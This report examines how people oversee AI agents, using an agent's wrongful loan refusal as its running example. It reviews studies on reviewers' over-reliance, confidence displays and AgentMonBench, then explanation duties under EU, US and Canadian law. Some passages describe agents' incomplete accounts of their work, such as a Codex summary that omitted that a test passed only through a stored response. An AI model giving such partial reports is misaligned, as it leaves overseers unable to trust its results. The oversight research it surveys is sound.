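Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. When participants identified a wrong answer, they did so faster with the new interface than with the original display (*g* = −0.65), but accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new interface (*g* = 0.85).

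The published averages also make it possible to work out the counts:

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they spotted it (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they missed it (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People spotted the same number of errors with both interfaces, so over-reliance stayed at 46%. The new interface's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the original. With the new interface, people were also more confident when they missed an error than when they found one.

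All of these effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The study is good evidence that a well-designed display doesn't automatically help people find errors, but it is too small to show how much faster or more overconfident such a display makes them.

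### Why a reasonable process persuades

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. It is natural to judge a colleague this way, since people who work sensibly are usually right. But a process summary mostly lists the kinds of steps the agent took, and that list can be the same for a sound run and a faulty one.

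In the loan refusal, for example, the agent took the same steps any loan officer would, and a description of those steps would fit a correct refusal equally well. The fault lies in the result of one step.

People also tend to check whatever is easy to check. In the third study, many participants verified calculations or compared screenshots with the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Someone who reviewed the loan this way would find the division correct and might feel reassured.

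Visible evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Nothing on the screen points to a missing employer, so readers have to think of it themselves.

Removing the process from the display doesn't solve the problem, because participants became disoriented without it. Those who used the specification display went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Participants also ranked the original trace best for checking an answer, although they liked it least overall.

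The ticks next to the requirements may have added to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. A loan display built this way could show "income verified" with a tick because the income tool had returned an answer. Vineis and colleagues' labels would be safer here because they would mark that requirement as ungrounded.

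### Checking without exposing the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in October that most people did check for errors, but about half the time their checks could not have revealed the fault. Lenders therefore could not solve the problem of missed errors just by requiring checks.

The study's 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a fault that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it contained a silent fault that the tests didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

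In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A test with a €50 charge and a €50 refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent fault, and traced how far people got in each:

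| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways and left 43 unfixed. In 34 of those tasks, they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault. In five they produced it but misread it, and in four they recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it.

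Even on the tasks they left unfixed, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. Participants who fixed one silent fault and missed the other tended to report checking more thoroughly on the one they fixed. Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they fixed, compared with 5.8 on the others, though part of that difference must be the time it takes to fix something.

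Knowledge of Python helped users fix silent faults. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For a lender, this suggests choosing reviewers for their knowledge of lending rather than of the agent.

Seeing a failure may also help people catch later faults, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with 8% to 75% of participants fixing the fault depending on the task. If the effect is real, a lender could keep its reviewers alert by regularly including known bad decisions among those they review.

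### How developers oversee agents at work

Both of these experiments gave people short tasks and told them to judge the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee agents in their own jobs. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work, partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

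For the final review, they relied on shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and summaries for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said.

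Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. Not every developer used them, and one reported reading and approving every line of important code. But the two experiments suggest that the first two shortcuts miss the most important errors, which leave the plan looking sensible and the tests passing. The interviews can't show how often such errors get through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

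### Letting a monitor choose what to show

If people can't read everything, a second model could pick out the choices that deserve their attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether such monitors can find decisions that affect the outcome but weren't shown to the user. An example from the loan run would be the decision to use €1,900 instead of the stated €2,600.

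The benchmark has three parts. In the first, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documentation of software projects, and the monitor must find the behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer covers. In the second, they made 500 changes to program behaviour that cause no existing test to fail. The third uses 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor sees only what happened before the objection.

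On the real sessions, the eight models tested as monitors cited at least one relevant entry in 34–55% of cases when they read the unmodified trace. Sun and colleagues then used ordinary software to group the entries into requests, actions and responses before the models read them, which raised the range to 37–61%. Even with the grouping, the best monitors cited none of the relevant entries in almost four in ten sessions. Without it, monitors also did worse on longer inputs.

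Sun and colleagues also added their monitor to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and tried it on five research tasks with known problems. In one, a test of a connection to an outside service had passed only because the program reused a stored response. Codex's output left this out without the monitor, but with it included a warning that the live connection remained unverified. The loan decision needed a similar warning about the second employer. But five selected cases are weak evidence of how often such a monitor works, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether people make better decisions after reading the monitor's warnings.

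### Longer explanations and more trust

The evidence is discouraging for another option, explaining each result at greater length. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared a language model's answers with and without an explanation. People relied more on explained answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17% of participants' own answers were correct. Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have uncovered the error.

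Length alone can have this effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is another reason to keep the loan notice short.

In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that explaining the AI's uncertainty had no effect on how confident people were in their decisions. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged 5.8 with an explanation of the uncertainty, 5.7 with an explanation of the AI's verdict and 5.8 with neither. People were more confident when the AI reported high certainty, and slightly more confident when its advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the averages were still between 5.6 and 5.8.

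### Percentages, labels and words

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on how to display confidence. The researchers showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a percentage (85% or 30%), a label (high or low confidence), a more prominent version of the label, a list of sources, sources combined with cautious or confident wording, or nothing.

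People hardly reacted to the level of confidence. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. A reported confidence of 30% indicates that an answer is probably wrong, so one would expect a far bigger difference. The experiment found no sign that the format changed this effect. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages at first, which isn't necessarily an advantage because some of the answers were wrong.

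These ratings are of a single answer that nobody had to act on. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. In the groups that saw a confidence level, trust fell by 1.4 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. Overall, trust fell by 0.15 points more when the stated confidence had been high. The researchers recommend cautious confidence figures partly for this reason, but the difference is small, and people who started out more trusting had more trust to lose.

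Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, whose answers help explain the weak effect. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings in the same interview. An applicant who took "85% confident" as the share of the answer that came from the cited source would have no reason to look for a missing employer.

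Cautious wording can have a stronger effect than a number. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites earlier work which found that people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but...") was less effective. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes evidence that hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. Hedging may have put them off right answers as well as wrong ones.

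A single confidence figure for a whole answer may be too crude, because an answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each reasoning step or each word, and a control group saw none.

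More detail didn't make people more careful. Scores for each word made them agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The scores came from three different methods and appeared as a bar, a diagram and coloured text, so something other than the level of detail may have caused these differences. Still, the result for steps should concern lenders, because a reviewer who sees a reassuring score next to the €1,900 might not ask for the payslip that would confirm or correct that figure.

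### Learning to correct a bad figure

People can learn to correct a miscalibrated confidence figure if they see enough results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, from its stated confidence alone, and told them the answer each time. For some participants, the confidence was systematically too high. In the first ten rounds, this group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% in a group whose AI was usually right above 50% confidence and usually wrong below it. By the last ten rounds, the rates were 19% and 18%.

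The researchers modelled this learning with the same formula as Platt scaling, as if participants were mentally recalibrating the AI's stated confidence. In the model, each person has one number for their general trust in the AI and another for how strongly they respond to its confidence. Both numbers change after each result, by an amount that depends on how wrong the person's expectation was. Participants began with too much trust, treating a stated 50% as about 65%.

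When higher confidence meant that the AI was *less* likely to be right, 44% of participants never adapted properly, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

The experiment was also far easier than most real work. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who knew the best cut-off would have judged 97% of cases correctly. In the audit of 200 loan decisions, the agent's confidence was almost useless for this, so experience would not have helped a reviewer much. Participants also got immediate feedback, whereas a lender may never learn that it wrongly refused someone. The applicant sees only one decision and can't learn how to interpret the confidence figure, so the lender has to correct it before showing it or leave it out.

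*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. An agent that always reports 85% could therefore make its reviewers too sure of their own judgement.

### Making people decide first

The displays described so far all show people the agent's answer and leave it to them to examine it. An older approach makes people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such designs, including one in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

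Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute the benefit to protection against anchoring, because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after having to approve one action after another. The dislike reported in the 2021 study also appears in *Engaging with AI* (2025), which found that people trusted a system less when it asked them questions or requested their feedback than when it simply gave its advice.

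Having the reviewer decide before seeing the agent's decision would work well for this loan. A reviewer who had only the application would divide €830 by €2,600, get 31.9% and approve. They would then see that the agent had refused, look for the reason and quickly find the two income figures. But the reviewer would be repeating the whole job, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. A lender could use this method only for a random sample of cases and for those where the stated and retrieved incomes differ.

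### Which design rules have evidence

Several rules for presenting an agent's work follow from these studies, but most of them have little evidence behind them:

| Rule | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with requirements and assumptions | People spotted 15 of 23 wrong answers with the specification display and 9 of 23 with the flowchart | **Small sample** (12 people), with different tasks for each display. The later interface led to no more errors found |
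| Show what the agent did not find | Participants in the same study asked for this, and one ranked the specification first because of it | **Small sample**, and only comments |
| Link each claim to its evidence | People found errors faster with the linked interface | **Small sample** (12 people), and the links were only one of several changes |
| Name the event a probability refers to | Interviewees gave the same percentage several meanings | **Small sample** (eight people), and no test of whether naming the event helps |
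| Make reviewers decide first | Reduced over-reliance in a controlled experiment | People dislike it |

The first four are still worth following. They take little effort, and the loan case, where the error was an unstated assumption about something the agent hadn't found, gives an independent reason for each. But a lender shouldn't assume that a display built on them will make its reviewers more accurate. It should measure how many planted errors the reviewers find with the old display and with the new one.

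Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest a further rule, that readers should be told which check would expose the most likely fault. Participants were willing to check but often didn't know what to look for. The researchers suggest that future systems highlight untested requirements, but they haven't tried this.

### A notice for the refused loan

Rewritten to these rules, and leaving aside any wording that the law requires, the lender's letter to the applicant might become:

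> We have refused your application for €12,000. We assumed that your whole income is €1,900 a month. If that is wrong, the decision may be wrong too.
>
> You told us about two jobs. Our income check found only one employer, and we did not look any further. (Link: result of the income check)
>
> Our limit for debt payments is 40% of income. With this loan, yours would be €830 a month, which is 43.7% of €1,900. (Link: calculation)
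>
> We are sure of this calculation. We are not sure that we have counted all your income.
>
> Please send us payslips from both jobs. If they show a total of at least €2,075 a month, the loan would be within the limit. You can also ask for a person to review the decision. (Link: contact the lending team)

The notice leaves out the agent's 85% confidence figure because nobody knows which event it refers to. The fourth paragraph instead separates the two things an applicant might take the figure to mean. If the lender later had a tested figure, it could write "we think there is a 60% chance that your total income is below €2,075 a month", though most applicants would probably find the request for payslips more useful.

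Writing the notice this way also makes the refusal look premature. A lender that has to admit it didn't look for the second employer might reasonably ask for the payslips before deciding.

For an applicant, appropriate reliance means challenging a wrong refusal and accepting a right one. The lender could test the notice by sending it to a random half of refused applicants and its usual letter to the other half, then checking everyone's income. A good notice would lead more wrongly refused applicants to send payslips, without a similar rise among correctly refused applicants.

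## What the law and regulators require

The notice drafted for the refused applicant left out any wording that the law requires. Legal requirements depend on the country and on which of three duties applies. A lender may have to explain a decision to the person it affects. The firm that supplies an AI system may have to document it for the firms that use it. Both may have to keep evidence for the authorities. All three duties are often called "transparency", but meeting one doesn't meet the others. For example, the applicant can't learn about the missing employer from an accuracy figure in a manual, and a supervisor needs evidence that can be compared across thousands of cases, which a good letter doesn't provide.

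### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the restriction covers the loan refusal, which no employee approved. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

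Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision. The main authority is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

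An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was inadequate. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. She went back to court, and the case reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025.

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let them understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The firm must provide the explanation even if its system is complex. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

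Under this standard, the lender can't just send the applicant the agent's trace. But the break-even income of €2,075 is the kind of information the Court meant, so the reversal condition Lumbroso proposed has some support in law.

The words "actually applied" also come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The Court of Justice of the EU held that if the company's real profiling had produced a different result from the one it reported to CK, the company had to explain the difference. CK had reason to be suspicious because she had seen a good score and a refusal, but the loan applicant might have none. If the postcode had tipped the agent towards refusal, a letter citing only the 40% limit would look sound but fail to describe the procedure actually applied.

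The applicant has a separate right to check whether the data are correct, under the opening words of Article 15(1). They can ask for all the personal data the lender holds about them, including both income figures, and can have incomplete data completed. They can make the same requests to the supplier of the income tool if the supplier decides for itself what data to collect and why.

### When the firm claims a trade secret

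Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets entitled it to say no more. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a firm that relies on secrecy must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which must then weigh the competing interests case by case and decide how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access where it would reveal a business secret.

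Suppose the lender didn't want to publish its 40% limit because applicants might adjust their figures to fit. It couldn't refuse to explain the decision for that reason alone. It would have to show the limit to the authority, which might well conclude that applicants can't contest a rejection without knowing the limit.

### Proposed changes and the new consumer credit rules

These rights may change, but they haven't yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its article on automated decisions. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise among member states removed several of the proposed changes. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states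 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 17 November the news site netzpolitik.org still described the amendments as plans (*Digitaler Omnibus*). The Dun & Bradstreet ruling therefore still applies to the current text.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. The right applies even if the assessment is only partly automated, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee click "approve". The lender must also tell a refused applicant if it used automated processing.

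For an EU applicant, the lender should therefore add something like this to its notice:

> An automated system made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. You can ask a member of our staff to explain the assessment, tell them why you disagree, and have the decision reviewed. You can also ask for a copy of the data we hold about you and have mistakes corrected. If you are not satisfied, you can complain to the data protection authority.

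### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for an explanation if:

- the deployer made a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure;
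- the decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it covers the loan agent.

A human decision can also qualify if the AI output influenced it, but it isn't clear how much influence is needed. Article 86 requires only that the decision was made on the basis of the output, whereas the Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, refers to a decision based "mainly" on it. The difference is irrelevant for an agent that refuses loans on its own.

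The right has two exceptions. EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The second exception could make the right much less valuable to borrowers, who already have the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive. The overlap with the GDPR is unresolved, according to *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, commissioned by an Austrian ministry. The manual advises firms to answer under both laws in a single reply.

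The manual also covers details that Article 86 does not specify. It recommends giving the main reasons, the person's data, the weight of each criterion, the effects of the decision and a rough account of how the system works. The reply should also describe what part people played, including whether anyone could have corrected the result and whether they did. Since Article 86 sets no deadline, the manual recommends the GDPR's limit of one month. These are recommendations, and a court might require less.

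For the loan, the lender would reply that the agent decided alone and that the main elements were the 40% limit and an income of €1,900. The reply should also mention the second job, although a lender could argue that it wasn't an element of the decision because the agent never used it. According to the preamble, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and this applicant can't do much without knowing that the second job was left out.

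According to the manual, the Act sets no direct fine for breaching Article 86. However, the Act requires member states to provide penalties for any infringement, so national law may penalise such breaches.

### What the 2026 delay means for Article 86

The EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Together with the other rules in this section, the timetable is:

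| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, formally including Article 86 |
| 20 November 2026 | National rules under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive |
| 1 January 2027 | California's rules for businesses already using automated decisions |
| 1 May 2027 | Canada's model-risk guideline |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit assessment |
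| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. It neither changes nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Act's general starting date did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). On paper, then, the right under Article 86 has existed since 2 August 2026.

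But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. On one reading, no credit system will legally be high-risk before 2 December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 against a lender until then. On the opposite reading, people can use it sooner, because it identifies the systems by referring to Annex III, which already exists. The EU's stated reasons for the delay lend some support to this second reading, since missing standards and unprepared national authorities have little to do with telling one person why a lender refused a loan.

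The first reading seems stronger because the list takes effect through Article 6, which also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. It would be odd to apply the list without those exemptions. But the text doesn't settle the question, and a court could decide otherwise.

Another provision could matter for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service on the starting date only if the system's design later changes significantly. "Operators" includes deployers, and vbw's *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), guidance from a Bavarian business association, also applies the rule to both providers and deployers. Read literally, it covers the whole Act apart from the prohibited practices. A lender that started using its agent in 2026 and never redesigned it might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under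 Article 86. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

It is hard to say what counts as a significant change in an agent's design. The lender might keep the same instructions and tools while its provider replaces the model. That could affect which loans the agent refuses more than rewriting the prompt would. A lender that wants to rely on the exemption would need the version records described earlier to show what changed and when.

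This does little to help the lender with this applicant, who can already use the GDPR. Article 86 would matter more to someone the other laws don't protect, such as a person affected by a decision based on somebody else's data.

### Documentation and evidence under the AI Act

The Act's duties to document systems and keep evidence are all in the postponed sections. From December 2027 the main ones for a new credit agent will be:

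| Article | Duty | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must record events automatically | The log should make it possible to spot missing employers as a recurring risk |
| 13 | The provider must supply instructions for use, with accuracy figures, known limits and, where applicable, information that helps to explain outputs | The instructions should warn that the income tool can miss an employer |
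| 14 | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and be aware of their tendency to over-rely on it | An employee could reverse the refusal |
| 15 | The system must be suitably accurate and robust, and the provider must declare its accuracy | The declared figure would cover many loans, not this one |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months | The lender needs the tool's answer when the applicant complains |
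| 26 | The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them | The applicant should learn that an agent was involved |

Article 12 sets out what logs are for, but it prescribes specific contents only for certain biometric systems. A provider could log every tool call without the figures it returned and argue that it had complied. The minimum retention period could also be too short. If the applicant complained in September about a refusal in January, a firm that kept logs only for the minimum period might already have deleted the evidence. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep these logs with their other regulatory records, which may have longer retention periods.

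Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center reads it as requiring general supervision of the system, so a missing approval in the loan record wouldn't by itself violate the Act.

Before first using a credit system, lenders must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments let them refer to their existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. Smaller providers can use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

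Two other amendments affect what authorities and auditors can find out. One lets bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the system, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The other lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect certain kinds of bias, but does not oblige them to check for bias. A lender that found a postcode effect in its reruns could use this provision to check whether ethnicity explained it.

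### Specific reasons in the United States

The American requirement to give reasons for refusing credit long predates language models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, and citing internal policy or a low score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

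An American lender could probably describe this refusal with a phrase from the regulation's sample form, "excessive obligations in relation to income". That phrase is specific and true to the trace, but it doesn't mention the second job. The American duty is weaker than the European one on this point, because the commentary says a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

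If the income tool belongs to a consumer reporting agency, as many employment databases do, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report, which may reveal the missing employer, and dispute its accuracy or completeness. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer application for 25 months after the notice, compared with six months under the AI Act.

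The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator for consumer lending, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. The first, from 2022, states that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The second, from 2023, warns lenders not to pick the nearest phrase on the sample form when it doesn't reflect the real reason. Both are only guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether either circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if both circulars were withdrawn.

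### California and Canada

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses that already use automated systems for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover "significant decisions", including lending, in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must notify people beforehand, usually let them opt out, and explain on request the system's logic and how the business used its output.

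California's rules probably wouldn't apply to the loan applicant. The underlying privacy act exempts personal information that falls under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers most of what people give lenders when they apply for consumer loans. A landlord who used the same agent to reject tenants would have more to explain under the rules than the lender would.

Guideline E-23 from OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies, and covers AI models, including those bought from other firms. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, have someone other than its developers review it, and monitor it in use.

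The guideline gives the applicant no right to an explanation. A supervisor would instead want to know whether the lender had tested the income tool's data before relying on it. Of the regimes discussed here, this one is the most likely to reveal the fault in every affected loan, but also the least likely to result in this applicant learning about it.

### Does any law require a confidence figure or a test of faithfulness?

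None of these regimes requires a confidence figure for each decision. Several require explanations to be true to the decision, but none prescribes a test:

| Regime | Must the explanation match the real reasons? | Prescribed test of this | Confidence for each decision | Accuracy of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, the procedure "actually applied" | None | No | No figure required |
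| AI Act | It must be clear and meaningful | None | No | Yes, in the instructions |
| US credit law | Yes, the factors actually considered | None | No | No figure required |
| California | It must explain the logic and use of the output | None | No | No figure required |
| Canada | No duty to the applicant | None | No | Monitored by the institution |

The CFPB's 2022 circular comes closest to requiring a test. A footnote says that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must still be able to validate those approximations, but it doesn't specify how. The counterfactual reruns described earlier would be a sensible way to do it. A lender that had run them would be much better able to defend its letter than one that had only asked the agent for its reasons.

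The AI Act's accuracy figures are a poor substitute for either, because a system with high overall accuracy could still often be wrong about applicants who have two jobs.

A lender that records a confidence figure anyway may have to disclose it. The agent's 85% relates to an identifiable applicant, so it is probably personal data that the applicant can request. If the lender used the figure, for example by sending every case below 80% to an employee, the figure would also be part of the procedure actually applied. The lender would then have to explain what the 85% refers to, and at present it can't.

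### Standards for logging and explainability

Technical standards could eventually supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers, but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The European Parliament and Council of the EU cited the late arrival of standards as a main reason for the 2026 delay.

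European standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a separate standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. In 2025 they published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that describes aims and methods for explainability but doesn't set a level that an explanation must reach.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 report from the US standards agency, NIST, is the clearest official statement of what is missing from the law. In it, NIST proposed that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and that a system should operate only when it has sufficient confidence in that output. These two principles correspond closely to faithfulness and calibrated confidence. A loan agent built on the second would have asked for payslips.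 But the principles are voluntary, and NIST didn't turn them into a test that a lender could pass or fail.

### When another firm holds the evidence

In CK's case, the phone operator refused the contract, but the credit agency knew how it had produced the rating. If the operator alone had owed her an explanation, she might have learned only that her score was too low. The Court of Justice had already closed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when another firm "draws strongly" on it, so the agency has to explain the score. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center expects Article 86 to work similarly, with the agency owing the explanation as the deployer of its own system.

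This solution probably doesn't fit the income tool, which supplied a fact rather than a judgement about the applicant. The lender made the decision and has to explain it, but other firms hold some of the evidence:

| Evidence | Who holds it | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| The application, the instructions and the tool's answer | The lender | From its own record, if it kept one |
| Why the tool missed the second employer | The tool's supplier | By contract, or through the applicant's own data rights |
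| The model's full reasoning text and changes to the model | The model's provider | By contract, if the provider agrees |

The Court's procedure for trade secrets doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the firm giving the explanation has the secret information. A lender can't give an authority reasoning text that its provider never showed it. Data protection authorities can demand information from a firm that processes data on the lender's behalf, but the applicant would have to complain first.

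The 2026 amendments to Article 25 of the AI Act should help from December 2027. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and services that sets out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Breaches can lead to a fine. If the lender built the agent itself, it is the provider and can insist on such an agreement with the model's provider and the income tool's supplier. If it bought a finished agent, the agreement is between the vendor and its suppliers, and the lender has to rely on the instructions for use.

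Article 25 also covers a lender that turns a general office agent into a credit agent. The lender becomes the provider, and the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Such a clause is easy to add, so many vendors will presumably include it.

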